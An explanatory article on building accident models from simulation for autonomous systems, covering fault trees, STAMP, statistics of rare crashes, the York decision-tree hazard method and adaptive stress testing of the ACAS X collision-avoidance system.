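# Learning accident models from simulation for the safety analysis of autonomous systems

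## Accident models, simulators and the shortage of accident data

An accident model describes how conditions and events lead to accidents. Safety engineers use accident models to investigate past accidents, prevent new ones and judge whether a system is fit for use. The oldest models are diagrams that experts draw from their knowledge of a machine. For autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and mobile robots, engineers can also run a computer simulation of the system many thousands of times, record which runs end in accidents, and fit a statistical or machine-learning model to the results. They use simulation mainly because autonomous systems crash too rarely, and their software changes too often, for anyone to learn how these systems fail from real accidents alone.

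### Basic terms

An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as a death, an injury or damage to property. An incident causes little or no loss but could have caused a serious one in slightly different circumstances. Usage varies. The driverless taxi company Waymo, for example, publishes its crash rates as "incidents per million miles".

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. A car travelling at 50 km/h ten metres behind a stationary lorry is in a hazardous state, because it can no longer stop in time. If it swerves into the next lane, the result is an incident if the lane is empty and probably an accident if another car is there. Because the same hazard can lead to either outcome depending on the surroundings, safety engineers try to prevent hazards and not only crashes.

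The term "accident model" is older than machine learning. Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, writes that such models typically show how causes relate to effects. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, argues that a model can also act as a filter, because it influences which data investigators collect and which factors they call causes. Her warning applies equally to models that a computer fits to data.

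### Models that experts draw up

Qureshi's review divides expert-built models into three families. Sequential models, which go back to Heinrich's domino theory of the 1940s, present an accident as a chain of events in a fixed order. Epidemiological models, from the 1980s, compare an accident to a disease that breaks out when several factors, some long hidden, combine. Systemic models treat an accident as emerging from interactions among a system's parts, including feedback loops.

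The fault tree is a sequential model. The analyst writes the accident at the top, its possible direct causes below it, and the causes of each of those below them, until the branches reach basic failures. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" gate joins causes that must coincide. Suppose a delivery drone falls on a crowd only if it loses power above people and its parachute also fails. If the power loss happens on one flight in 10,000 and the parachute fails one time in 100, the tree gives one such accident per million flights. The multiplication assumes the failures are independent. If one battery powers both the motors and the parachute release, the true rate could be much higher.

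Besides objecting to the arithmetic of event chains, Leveson argues that the choice of events, and of the links between them, is partly subjective. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who had asked for the approach called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different radio beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Neither event is disputed, but Leveson lists seven logically sufficient explanations of the link between them, from a crew that skipped a check to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. A tree of component failures also has no obvious place for accidents in which no part breaks. When the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander were lost, every component met its specification, and the fault lay in how the components affected one another.

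Leveson's own model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a control problem. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operators, and software constrains machinery, while feedback flows back up. The analyst asks which constraint would have prevented the loss and why the controller responsible did not enforce it, for example because feedback arrived late or two controllers issued conflicting commands. The analysis includes management and training, which event chains tend to leave out, but it produces a structured explanation rather than a probability.

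### From simulator runs to a learned model

A learned accident model is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a situation and usually returns the estimated probability that a run starting from that situation ends in an accident. An algorithm learns the function from examples, so nobody has to write down the mechanism. Experts still use their judgement to choose the inputs, build the simulator and define a bad outcome.

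To model a driverless car meeting a pedestrian who has stepped into its lane, the engineer first chooses the inputs, which here are the car's speed, the distance to the pedestrian, the grip of the road and the delay before the brakes act. The list might also include a deviation, which is a departure from intended behaviour that the engineer introduces on purpose, such as a failed camera. A condition missing from the list cannot appear in the finished model, so the choice of inputs is a new form of the filter Leveson describes.

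The engineer must also decide how often each combination of inputs should occur. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes simulators for almost always drawing physical conditions independently. Low grip, late braking and poor visibility may then each occur at a realistic rate while the dangerous combination of all three does not.

A run is one execution of the simulator from a starting state to an outcome. The simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it works out what the car's sensors would detect, passes this to the driving software, receives steering and braking commands, and moves every object accordingly. If the software is the same code that drives the real car, a run can expose interactions that no expert foresaw. This partly addresses Leveson's point about accidents without broken parts, but not her point about organisations, because a simulator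 of roads and cars does not model safety culture.

The simulator logs the run, and the engineer reduces the log to a row of training data containing the input values, a few measurements of what happened, and a label. The rows below are illustrative. They assume that the pedestrian stands still and use the textbook formula for stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is speed, *t* the delay, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity.

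| Speed (m/s) | Distance to pedestrian (m) | Friction | Brake delay (s) | Gap after stopping (m) | Impact speed (m/s) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16.6 | none | no accident |
| 13 | 30 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6.2 | none | no accident |
| 13 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 | none | 2.8 | accident |
| 13 | 30 | 0.3 | 1.0 | none | 8.3 | accident |

The engineer then fits a model, such as a regression formula, a decision tree or a neural network, to thousands of such rows, holding some back to test it. People can read a small model directly. In these four rows, friction determines whether the car hits the pedestrian, and the delay determines how hard. A large network is harder to read, so engineers query it for the riskiest combination of conditions or for the average risk over a realistic mix of them. When the model stands in for a slow simulator, engineers call it a surrogate model,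 and they can run millions of queries on it in the time the simulator takes for a few runs.

All four rows share one speed, so an algorithm trained only on them might learn that low friction means a collision. At 10 metres per second, however, the car stops short of the pedestrian in all four combinations.

The last step is to compare the model with reality. A good score on the held-back rows shows only that the model reproduces the simulator. To find out whether it describes the actual car, engineers need real outcomes from test tracks, fleet logs or incident databases. They may use some of these outcomes to adjust the simulator until its output agrees with them (calibration), but they must keep others for an independent check (validation). Both uses require data on real accidents, which is scarce.

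### Why real accidents are too few

An accident-free record puts an upper bound on the rate of fatal events. If these events occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the value of *λ* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a record with no fatal events even less likely. Solving e^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λ* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

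The United States recorded 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. A fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. The required distance grows as roads get safer: *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which raises the distance to about 272 million miles. NHTSA's later *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates, so 1.10 is the fairer benchmark.

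*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), concluded that test driving autonomous vehicles would take millions and perhaps billions of miles. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the study required 275 million miles without a failure, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on Engineering.com. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

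A few accidents are not much more informative than none. If a fleet has four accidents, the obvious estimate of the expected number is four, but quite different underlying rates could have produced that count by chance. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected number runs from about 1.1, where the probability of four or more accidents is 2.5%, to about 10.2, where the probability of four or fewer is 2.5%. The upper limit is more than nine times the lower. The normal approximation, four plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of four, gives 0.1 to 7.9 and so understates the upper limit. With no accidents, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the expected number is known to be exactly zero.

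Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers generally takes longer than showing that it is no worse, unless the difference is large. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50% and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It criticises all three for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. RAND's figure can be reconstructed from the older rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and a fleet 20% safer about 43.6. The fleet's count has a standard deviation of 6.6, so the gap of 10.9 is just wide enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided test. The bell curve causes little error at 44 deaths, but the criticism matters much more for fleets with fewer than ten deaths.

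By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation above. This record does not establish how their fatality rate compares with the national one, because Waymo groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury, and its benchmark covers surface streets in its own cities, whereas the national rate includes motorways and country roads. In the combined category, the company reports 55 fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The upper limit of the Poisson interval for three events is only 8.8, so the difference is far too large to attribute to chance. But three crashes provide only three training examples, from which a model could learn almost nothing about the conditions in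 which the cars fail.

These calculations also assume that the cars, the software and the roads stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to the System Safety mailing list, concedes that this is normally false but defends the calculations because a safety claim that fails even under such generous assumptions is overoptimistic. The post makes a fairer complaint about the RAND approach, which is that it assumes no earlier evidence of safety, whereas no developer puts a car on the road without some. Engineers should ask how much road miles add to that evidence. Much of the earlier evidence comes from simulation.

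Crashes by human drivers are far more numerous, but the records seldom contain what a learned model needs. Police databases hold millions of crashes but describe each only briefly. Instrumented cars record speed, braking and surroundings in fine detail, but they capture few crashes. According to Li and colleagues, SHRP 2, a large American study using such cars, recorded between 1,000 and 2,000 crashes, most of them minor, over millions of miles. Human crashes also reflect human failures, which may not resemble those of driving software.

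### Why plain simulation has the same trouble

A simulator can run day and night on many computers at once, and nobody gets hurt. If it draws situations at their natural frequency, however, accidents are as rare in it as on the road. Let *p* be the probability that a run ends in an accident and *N* the number of runs. The share of runs that end in an accident estimates *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error *e*, which for small *p* is close to 1/√(*pN*). Rearranged, the number of runs is

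*N* ≈ 1/(*p* · *e*²).

For an accident probability of three in a million and a relative error of 10%, this comes to about 33 million runs. The precision depends on the number of accidents in those runs, which is about 100. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. If each run takes ten seconds of processor time, 33 million runs take more than ten years on one processor or about four days on a thousand, and a new version of the driving software may require repeating them. Death rates are even harder to estimate. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the same 10% error requires about 9 billion simulated miles.

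Random runs also make poor training data. In the example above, a model that always predicted "no accident" would be right 99.9997% of the time. An algorithm that simply maximises accuracy could therefore improve very little by learning to predict the 100 accidents.

More computing power reduces the statistical error but not the error from an inaccurate simulator. The 33 million runs measure the accident rate in the simulator, which equals the rate on the road only if the simulator is accurate. Li and colleagues doubt that simulators usually model crashes accurately. Simulated drivers, even with random variation, do not make the full range of human mistakes, and developers tend to report total simulated distance instead of checking whether the runs covered the dangerous combinations. A simulator can therefore match everyday traffic well but omit the kinds of collision that kill people.

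### Four purposes for a learned model

Researchers have responded to the shortage in four ways, which differ in what the learned accident model is for. Some look for hazards by deliberately introducing faults and other deviations into simulation runs and learning which combinations lead to accidents. Others measure accident rates by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then weighting the results to recover the events' true frequency, a method called importance sampling. A third group rebuilds recorded crashes in simulation and changes one thing at a time, such as the driver, to see whether the crash still happens. Li and colleagues favour the fourth approach, which infers accidents from near misses, because these are much more common than crashes and may carry much of the same information.

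## The case for learning hazard rules from simulated faults

Engineers who look for hazards by hand usually consider one failure at a time, but accidents often have several causes, and a system with 18 possible failures has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations of them. The problem is worse for a system of systems, a group of separately built machines that work together, such as the aircraft in a controlled airspace or the vehicles of a military unit. Its members move, join, leave and exchange information, so an error in one can cause an accident elsewhere. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) of the University of York proposed simulating the combinations and using a learning algorithm to condense the results into rules that a safety engineer can read. Alexander developed the method in a doctoral thesis the following year,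 and Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly (2008) summarised it in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*.

### Choosing the deviations and the runs

The York method starts with a multi-agent model, a simulation in which each aircraft, vehicle or radar station is a separate agent with its own physical abilities and rules of behaviour. Engineers give the agents a mission in a simulated environment. They also list the accidents they fear, such as a mid-air collision, and check at each stage of modelling that the simulation can still produce them. The model needs more detail about how agents communicate than a performance model would, because engineers can disturb only the mechanisms it contains. For example, they can't study the effects of a radio failure if the model treats the radio link as perfect.

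The engineers derive the deviations using guide words from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In this technique from the chemical industry, a team of experts works through a design and asks what would happen if each flow were missing, late or too large. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly applied seven guide words to every channel between agents: omission, commission (an unexpected interaction), early, late, too much, too little and conflicting. For a message that reports an enemy position, "omission" means the message is lost, and "late" means it arrives after the guns have chosen another target. The later version of the method applies five guide words to a six-part model of a generic agent, which shifts attention from the links between agents to the agents themselves.

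Running every combination of deviations is practical only for toy models. In the later version, engineers therefore give each deviation a probability, multiply the probabilities in each combination, and skip the combination if the product is too small. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly take their cut-off from the nuclear industry, where analysts treat a failure as "incredible" if its probability is below 10⁻⁷ per year of operation, or about 10⁻¹¹ per hour. Suppose each of 18 deviations has a probability of 10⁻³ per run, and one run represents an hour of operation. A combination of three deviations has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and is simulated, while a combination of four has a probability of 10⁻¹² and is skipped. Only 988 of the 262,144 combinations contain three deviations or fewer, so the cut-off reduces computing time by more than 99%.

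Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly made this assumption for illustration and called it somewhat naïve, since failures that look independent often share a cause. If a single power fault disables four radios in one run out of a thousand, the combination has a probability of at least 10⁻³, a billion times the calculated figure. The cut-off would still exclude the combination from simulation, so no algorithm could learn about it. Engineers can avoid this error by listing the power fault as a separate deviation, but only if they have thought of it.

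### How a decision tree turns runs into rules

After each run, the engineers record which deviations were present and which accidents happened. They then fit a decision tree, a model that classifies each case through a series of tests. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly used C4.5, a standard tree-building algorithm. They rejected neural networks because analysts had to be able to read the result.

In an invented example of how the algorithm works, engineers simulate two aircraft with two possible deviations, loss of the radio and late sensor data, and run each combination ten times.

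| Radio | Sensor data | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | On time | 10 | 0 |
| Lost | On time | 10 | 1 |
| Working | Late | 10 | 1 |
| Lost | Late | 10 | 8 |

The algorithm looks for the question that best separates collisions from safe runs. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy,

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of runs that end in a collision. Entropy is zero when all the runs end the same way and reaches its maximum of one bit when half of them end in a collision. Here 10 of the 40 runs do, so the starting entropy is *H*(0.25) = 0.81 bits.

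Splitting on radio loss produces two groups of 20. The group without a radio has nine collisions and an entropy of *H*(0.45) = 0.99, and the group with a working radio has one collision and an entropy of *H*(0.05) = 0.29. The average entropy is 0.64, so the split gains about 0.17 bits. C4.5 divides this gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is one bit for two equal groups, so the value stays the same. Splitting on late data would gain as much, because the table is symmetrical. The algorithm has to break the tie arbitrarily, so a failure's position at the top of the tree is not evidence that it matters more.

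Suppose the algorithm splits on the radio first. Among the runs without a working radio, splitting on late data gains a further 0.40 bits, because eight of the ten runs with late data end in collision, compared with one of the ten with on-time data. Among the runs with a working radio, one of the ten with late data ends in collision and none of the others do. The tree would predict "no collision" for both groups, so the algorithm can prune that split. The resulting rule predicts a collision only if the radio is lost and the sensor data are late. It fits 36 of the 40 runs. The exceptions are two safe runs with both deviations and two collisions with only one.

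The frequencies in the tree are not accident probabilities. A quarter of these runs end in a collision because the engineers chose to run each combination equally often. If each deviation really occurs on one flight in a thousand, independently of the other, and the shares in the table are exact, the collision rate is

2 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001² × 0.8 ≈ 0.0002,

or one in 5,000 flights. More than 99% of those collisions involve a single deviation, which the rule classes as safe. The double failure is by far the most dangerous condition, but it is so rare that it causes hardly any of the accidents. Dependence changes this balance too. If each deviation still occurs on one flight in a thousand but a shared fault makes them coincide on one flight in 10,000, the double failure accounts for about 31% of the collisions.

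Weighting corrects for the engineers' choice of runs, but not for small samples. None of the ten runs without deviations ended in a collision, but with so few runs the true collision rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and nearly all real flights would be free of deviations. A tree trained on selected runs can therefore help engineers decide what to investigate, but estimating the accident rate requires a different experimental design.

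### A simulated military unit

Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly tried the method on a model of a military unit with pilotless reconnaissance aircraft, unmanned guns, and helicopters carrying infantry. The reconnaissance aircraft look for enemy positions and add them to a picture that all the agents share. The guns fire at each position until the aircraft report that it is weak enough, and the helicopters then fly in to take it. They ran all of the roughly 260,000 combinations of 18 failures in simulation and studied the results by hand. They found three hazards: friendly forces in the field of fire of inaccurate artillery, a pilotless aircraft that cannot detect others in shared airspace, and a helicopter that comes within range of a strong enemy unit. They then gave the learning algorithm only the first 8,000 runs, to see whether its rules would cover the same hazards.

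The algorithm built a separate tree for each type of accident. One tree tested a single condition, predicting that reconnaissance aircraft 1 and 4 collide if the air sensors of aircraft 4 have failed and otherwise do not. Another was harder to interpret. It predicted that a gun hits helicopter 1 if reconnaissance aircraft 4 has lost communications and aircraft 2 has not. Watching some of these runs showed that without reports from aircraft 4, the unit discovers the enemy positions in a different order. This changes the order in which the guns fire and the helicopters set off, and one helicopter arrives while a gun is shelling its destination. If aircraft 2 also loses communications, the order changes again and the helicopter survives. Aircraft 4 turned out to cover a large number of enemy positions, so one suggested remedy was to share the search more evenly, perhaps with an additional aircraft.

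The method helps here by linking a familiar failure to an accident that analysts could miss. Loss of communications is an obvious failure to list, but few analysts would work out by hand that it can affect the order of targets and so lead to friendly fire on a helicopter.

The algorithm produced rules for eight specific accidents, and the authors concluded that these corresponded to all three hazards. The match is looser than that suggests, because one hazard on the manual list was inaccurate artillery, whereas one of the two rules that predict the hit on helicopter 1 requires the third gun to fire accurately. The rule and that hazard lead to the same kind of accident in different ways. The authors left open whether an engineer who read the rules would discover the hazards or only learn that the accidents could happen.

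The accuracy figures also need care. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly scored each tree on the runs used to build it, which included only runs with the accident in question and runs with no accident. Of the 8,000 runs, 192 had no accident. In 6,657 runs, enemy fire hit helicopter 1, so a model that always predicted a hit would have been right for 97.2% of the runs kept for that tree. The 54-rule tree scored 96.7%. The training set for the gun that hits helicopter 1 held 14 accidents and the 192 accident-free runs. It left out the other 7,794 runs, in which different accidents happened, so the tree cannot show whether the same failures usually lead to a different accident.

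The thesis added two larger case studies, one hypothetical and one from industry. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly report that these yielded "some interesting hazards" and call the results promising, but say the work needs to be repeated in a real development project.

### Tracing a single run

A learned rule describes how to cause an accident in a simulator, but not the events between the fault and the accident. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly had to work those out by watching simulation runs. The later version of the method speeds this up with a tracing tool by Lam and Barber.

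The tool takes the log of one run, an event that the engineer wants to explain, and a set of rules about which types of event can cause which others, which Lam and Barber call background knowledge. It uses the rules to search the log for earlier events that could have caused the event, then repeats the search for each of those until it reaches either the starting state of the run or an external event. The result is a graph of causes. For a bombing, the graph might lead from the release of a laser-guided bomb back to the choice of an air-strike plan, then to the goal of destroying an enemy unit, and finally to a sensor report of that unit's position. If the "enemy unit" was a civilian car, the engineer can start by checking that sensor report.

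The decision tree compares thousands of runs but does not show what happens within each one, so tracing complements it by examining a single run in detail. The tracing tool can link two types of event only if someone has added a rule connecting them to its background knowledge. Even a plausible chain of events does not prove that the accident would have been avoided without the first event, which requires a further experiment.

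### What the method claims, and three worries about it

The York researchers make modest claims for the method. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly write that if it finds "one hazard" that other means did not find, "then it is useful". They accept that it may miss some hazards and suggest others that prove unrealistic, as long as checking the false ones does not take too much work. They do not claim that it can confirm a system is safe. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly likewise treat a surprising simulation result as a hypothesis that engineers must test by other means.

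This standard is reasonable for a tool used alongside existing techniques, most of which also analyse a model of the system instead of the system itself. It is also undemanding, because a single success justifies the method, and a failure to find anything counts neither against the method nor as evidence that the system is safe.

The paper's biggest concern is completeness. A safety case, the structured argument that a developer presents to a regulator, has to give some confidence that no serious hazard is missing. The analysis may overlook hazards that the model contains, and the model may lack hazards that exist in reality. Running more simulations reduces only the first kind of omission. The paper concludes that confidence in completeness can never come from observation alone and must rest on a theory of when a hazard analysis is good enough. No such theory seems near. *Is the "System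 of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?* (Rae and Alexander, 2011) states that no deterministic method exists for finding a system's full set of hazards.

It is easier to estimate how much a model leaves out when the subject is air traffic control, where experts have been collecting hazards for decades. In *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013) started from 525 general hazards, ranging from a transponder that sends the wrong call sign to animals on the runway. They took about half of these at random and asked which ones an agent-based model could represent. The 13 building blocks already in use at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, such as models of human error and of what each agent believes about the others, could represent 58% of the hazards well and could not represent 30% at all. With 25 more building blocks, the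 share represented well rose to 92%. The higher figure overstates how well the approach works, because the researchers designed the last 14 blocks for hazards that the others had failed to cover, and they judged the fit by reasoning without running a simulation. The 58% is a better guide to what a mature model may omit before anyone checks it against a list, though even the list contains only hazards that somebody has already thought of.

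Some omissions come from wrong assumptions about where a system will operate. In *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, Ireland, Innes and colleagues (2023) look for these directly by combining simulation and formal logic with a hazard analysis based on STAMP, Leveson's control model of accidents. Their proof of concept uses a simple car door lock as the example.

The second worry is that engineers who see no accidents in a detailed, attractively animated simulation may take this as evidence that the real system has no hazards. The York researchers argue that an analysis should raise confidence only in proportion to its adequacy, but without a measure of completeness, nobody can say how much confidence it justifies.

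They also worry that the tracing tool's explanations may be too compelling. An engineer who receives a neat account of an accident may stop looking for others. The explanation involving the helicopter and the silent reconnaissance aircraft carries this risk. It is plausible and suggests a remedy, but the authors arrived at it by watching some of the runs where the accident occurred. They did not report rerunning the simulation with the search areas rearranged, which would have tested both the explanation and the remedy.

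### Adding simulation to expert judgement

The decision-tree method does not use experts' opinions after the deviations are listed. Downes (2013), in the Loughborough University doctoral thesis *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, kept those opinions and used simulation to revise them. Downes began with an ordinary HAZOP and expressed the team's beliefs about causes and effects as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event and each link carries conditional probabilities. Downes then updated the probabilities using Monte Carlo runs, which draw their conditions at random.

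In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung describe an early version of this approach for a pilotless aircraft that must stay at least 500 feet horizontally from other traffic. Guide words are used to list ways the command to manoeuvre could deviate, such as being missing, late or in conflict with another command. A network links each deviation to possible design flaws, such as slow detection of the threat or a poor estimate of its distance. Engineers can then infer which flaw probably caused a dangerous behaviour in the simulation.

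As an example with invented numbers, suppose the experts consider slow detection and poor distance estimates equally likely explanations for a late manoeuvre. If the simulated aircraft manoeuvres late in 60% of runs with slow detection and in 20% of runs with poor estimates, Bayes's rule raises the probability of slow detection from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

Unlike a tree, the network gives the probability of each explanation and makes the experts' starting beliefs explicit, but those beliefs affect the answer. Here all the probability is divided between two flaws, so if the real cause is a third that nobody listed, more runs will only increase confidence in the wrong explanation. Downes also surveyed people with relevant expertise about simulated behaviour and concluded that the quality of a hazard study depends on the participants' experience. This supports giving participants more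 information, but it does not establish that the enhanced study finds more real hazards. As a separate warning sign, Downes calculated a Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two almost identical starting states drift apart. A high value indicates that small differences can have large effects, so a few runs may be a poor guide to the rest.

### Air traffic and the search for novel hazards

The University of York returned to the problem in ASHiCS (Automating the Search for Hazards in Complex Systems), a project for the European air traffic research programme SESAR. The researchers used a commercial air traffic simulator and replaced the fixed list of combinations with a search that repeatedly altered the most dangerous situations found so far. Clegg and Alexander's *Searching air sectors for risk* describes a sector that twenty aircraft enter within an hour. One of them suddenly loses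 cabin pressure and has to descend to about 10,000 feet through the traffic below. The computer gave each run a risk score and looked for entry times that raised the score.

The search found riskier situations than a million random runs, which took about a week. Clegg and Alexander then tried to learn from the random runs which traffic patterns predict high risk, but failed. The risk score had a correlation of 0.11 with when the stricken aircraft entered and −0.03 with where it lost pressure. Linear models based on the other aircraft's entry times relative to the stricken aircraft's did little better.

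The choice of data and model may explain much of this. Clegg and Alexander used only the 131 best-scoring scenarios for the linear models, which left few low-risk cases for comparison. A linear model is also poorly suited to conflicts that depend on timing, because an aircraft can avoid them by passing either earlier or later. A decision tree can represent a dangerous interval with two thresholds, but they did not try one.

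The University of York's *Final Project Report* (2013) describes how narrow the dangerous conditions were. The researchers took the best scenario from one search and ran 5,000 slight variations on it. Three scored higher and the vast majority scored far lower. Small changes in the entry times of three of the twenty aircraft accounted for all the conflicts. An analyst can therefore focus on three aircraft and a few critical moments instead of the whole crowded sector. The variations did not cover other possible traffic in the sector, which may include a worse situation, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not show they had found the worst case.

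In a summary of the project, the University of York looked forward to algorithms that would find hazards and also offer "causal traces" of how they develop. Clegg and Alexander had not yet built any tracing into the search. The team had expected to find new kinds of hazard and to "know them when we saw them", but by the end they advised against planning university research that way. They would instead plant known faults in a simulation and see whether the search found them, and would look for unexpected hazards only during the development of a real system. Researchers can measure what share of planted faults a search finds, but they can't do this for novel hazards because nobody knows how many there are. The team also planned to move from air traffic to the control software of a single mobile robot, in which faults are easier to plant and their effects easier to understand.

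## The case for searching simulators for likely failures

The York method treats each deviation as either present or absent in a run, but many accidents also depend on when something goes wrong. If each of the 18 failures in the York study could begin at any of 50 moments, or not at all, there would be 51¹⁸ combinations, or about 5 × 10³⁰, which is too many to list. Gusts of wind, sensor errors and the movements of other road users vary continuously, which adds more possibilities.

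Other researchers therefore use an algorithm to search the simulator for the most likely failures. Finding any failure at all is easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the vehicle's lane too late for any driver to respond. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, argue that designers who cannot eliminate every failure need to know which ones are most probable. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) supports this priority on the grounds that failures found in realistic settings are more likely to recur after deployment.

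### How adaptive stress testing works

In adaptive stress testing, a disturbance is anything random that the system under test does not control, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. Engineers supply a probability model for the disturbances, based on data or expert judgement. An ordinary simulation draws each disturbance from that model at random. In a stress test, a learning algorithm instead picks one disturbance per time step and receives a score based on the run's outcome.

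The aim is to find the sequence of disturbances *x*₀, *x*₁, … with the highest probability among all those that end in a failure. The score has three parts:

- At each step, the algorithm receives log *p*(*x* | *s*), the log-probability of the chosen disturbance *x* given the simulator's current state *s*.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus, *R*.
- If the run ends safely, it loses *d*, the distance by which the failure was missed.

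The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the step scores add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. The miss distance guides the search before it finds any failure, because a run in which two aircraft pass 200 feet apart scores better than one in which they pass 2,000 feet apart.

The bonus for reaching a failure has to be large enough that a failing run outscores a safe one. Suppose an undisturbed run misses a failure by 5 metres, and the likeliest failing run has a log-probability 12 lower than the undisturbed one. Without a bonus, the safe run scores −5 and the failing run −12, so the search returns the safe run. With a bonus of 100, the failing run scores 88 and the search returns it instead.

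The search uses the log-probabilities to choose between different ways of failing. Suppose the errors of a car's distance sensor follow a bell curve, and the car will crash after either a single error of 4 standard deviations or four consecutive errors of 1.5. An error of *z* standard deviations lowers the log-probability by *z*²/2, so the single large error lowers it by 8 and the four moderate ones lower it by a total of 4.5. The search returns the four moderate errors, which are e³·⁵, or about 33, times as likely. Adding the reductions in this way assumes that each error is independent of the one before, as Lee and colleagues also assume about disturbances.

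Any reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that learns by trial and error to maximise a score, can do the searching. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the start of the run, and each branch is a disturbance. On each pass, the algorithm works down the tree, choosing at every node the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the average score of earlier runs through that branch, *N* the number of visits to the node, *n* the number of times the algorithm has taken the branch, and *c* a constant. The second term favours branches that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new node, it completes the run with random disturbances and uses the final score to update the averages along the path. Because disturbances vary continuously, it could keep adding new branches and never revisit an old one. Lee and colleagues therefore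 capped the number of branches at about 0.5*N*⁰·⁸⁵, which allows roughly 25 after 100 visits.

The method does not require access to the system's internals. The aircraft software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program that hid its internal state, so their algorithm chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step instead of choosing the disturbance directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier moment by replaying them. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm cannot learn, for example, that a slightly stronger gust would be slightly worse.

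### The test on an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues stress-tested ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Their results concern prototypes tested before the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to an older system, TCAS.

Each simulation placed two aircraft with the same system on courses likely to bring them close together, using a statistical model fitted to American radar data. The sensors had no noise. Pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the search controlled how they flew otherwise. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers searched 100 starting positions, with 2,000 passes for each, and found near-collisions from 18 of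 them. With three aircraft converging on one point and 1,000 passes for each start, they found near-collisions from 25 of 100. Ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

The 18% figure is the share of starting positions from which an adversarial search found a failure, not an accident rate. The remaining positions are not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed failures. In about six million randomly simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000.

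The individual failures were more useful to the designers than the count. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded to an instruction to climb. By the time the pilot obeyed, that aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. In the three-aircraft tests, the systems coordinated in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three were then told to fly at the same climb rate, which left them no further apart. The ACAS X team already knew about this weakness in the design and was working on it.

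Other failures occurred only when pilots did something they hardly ever do, such as suddenly diving towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. The accuracy of the probability model therefore limits how well a search can identify likely failures.

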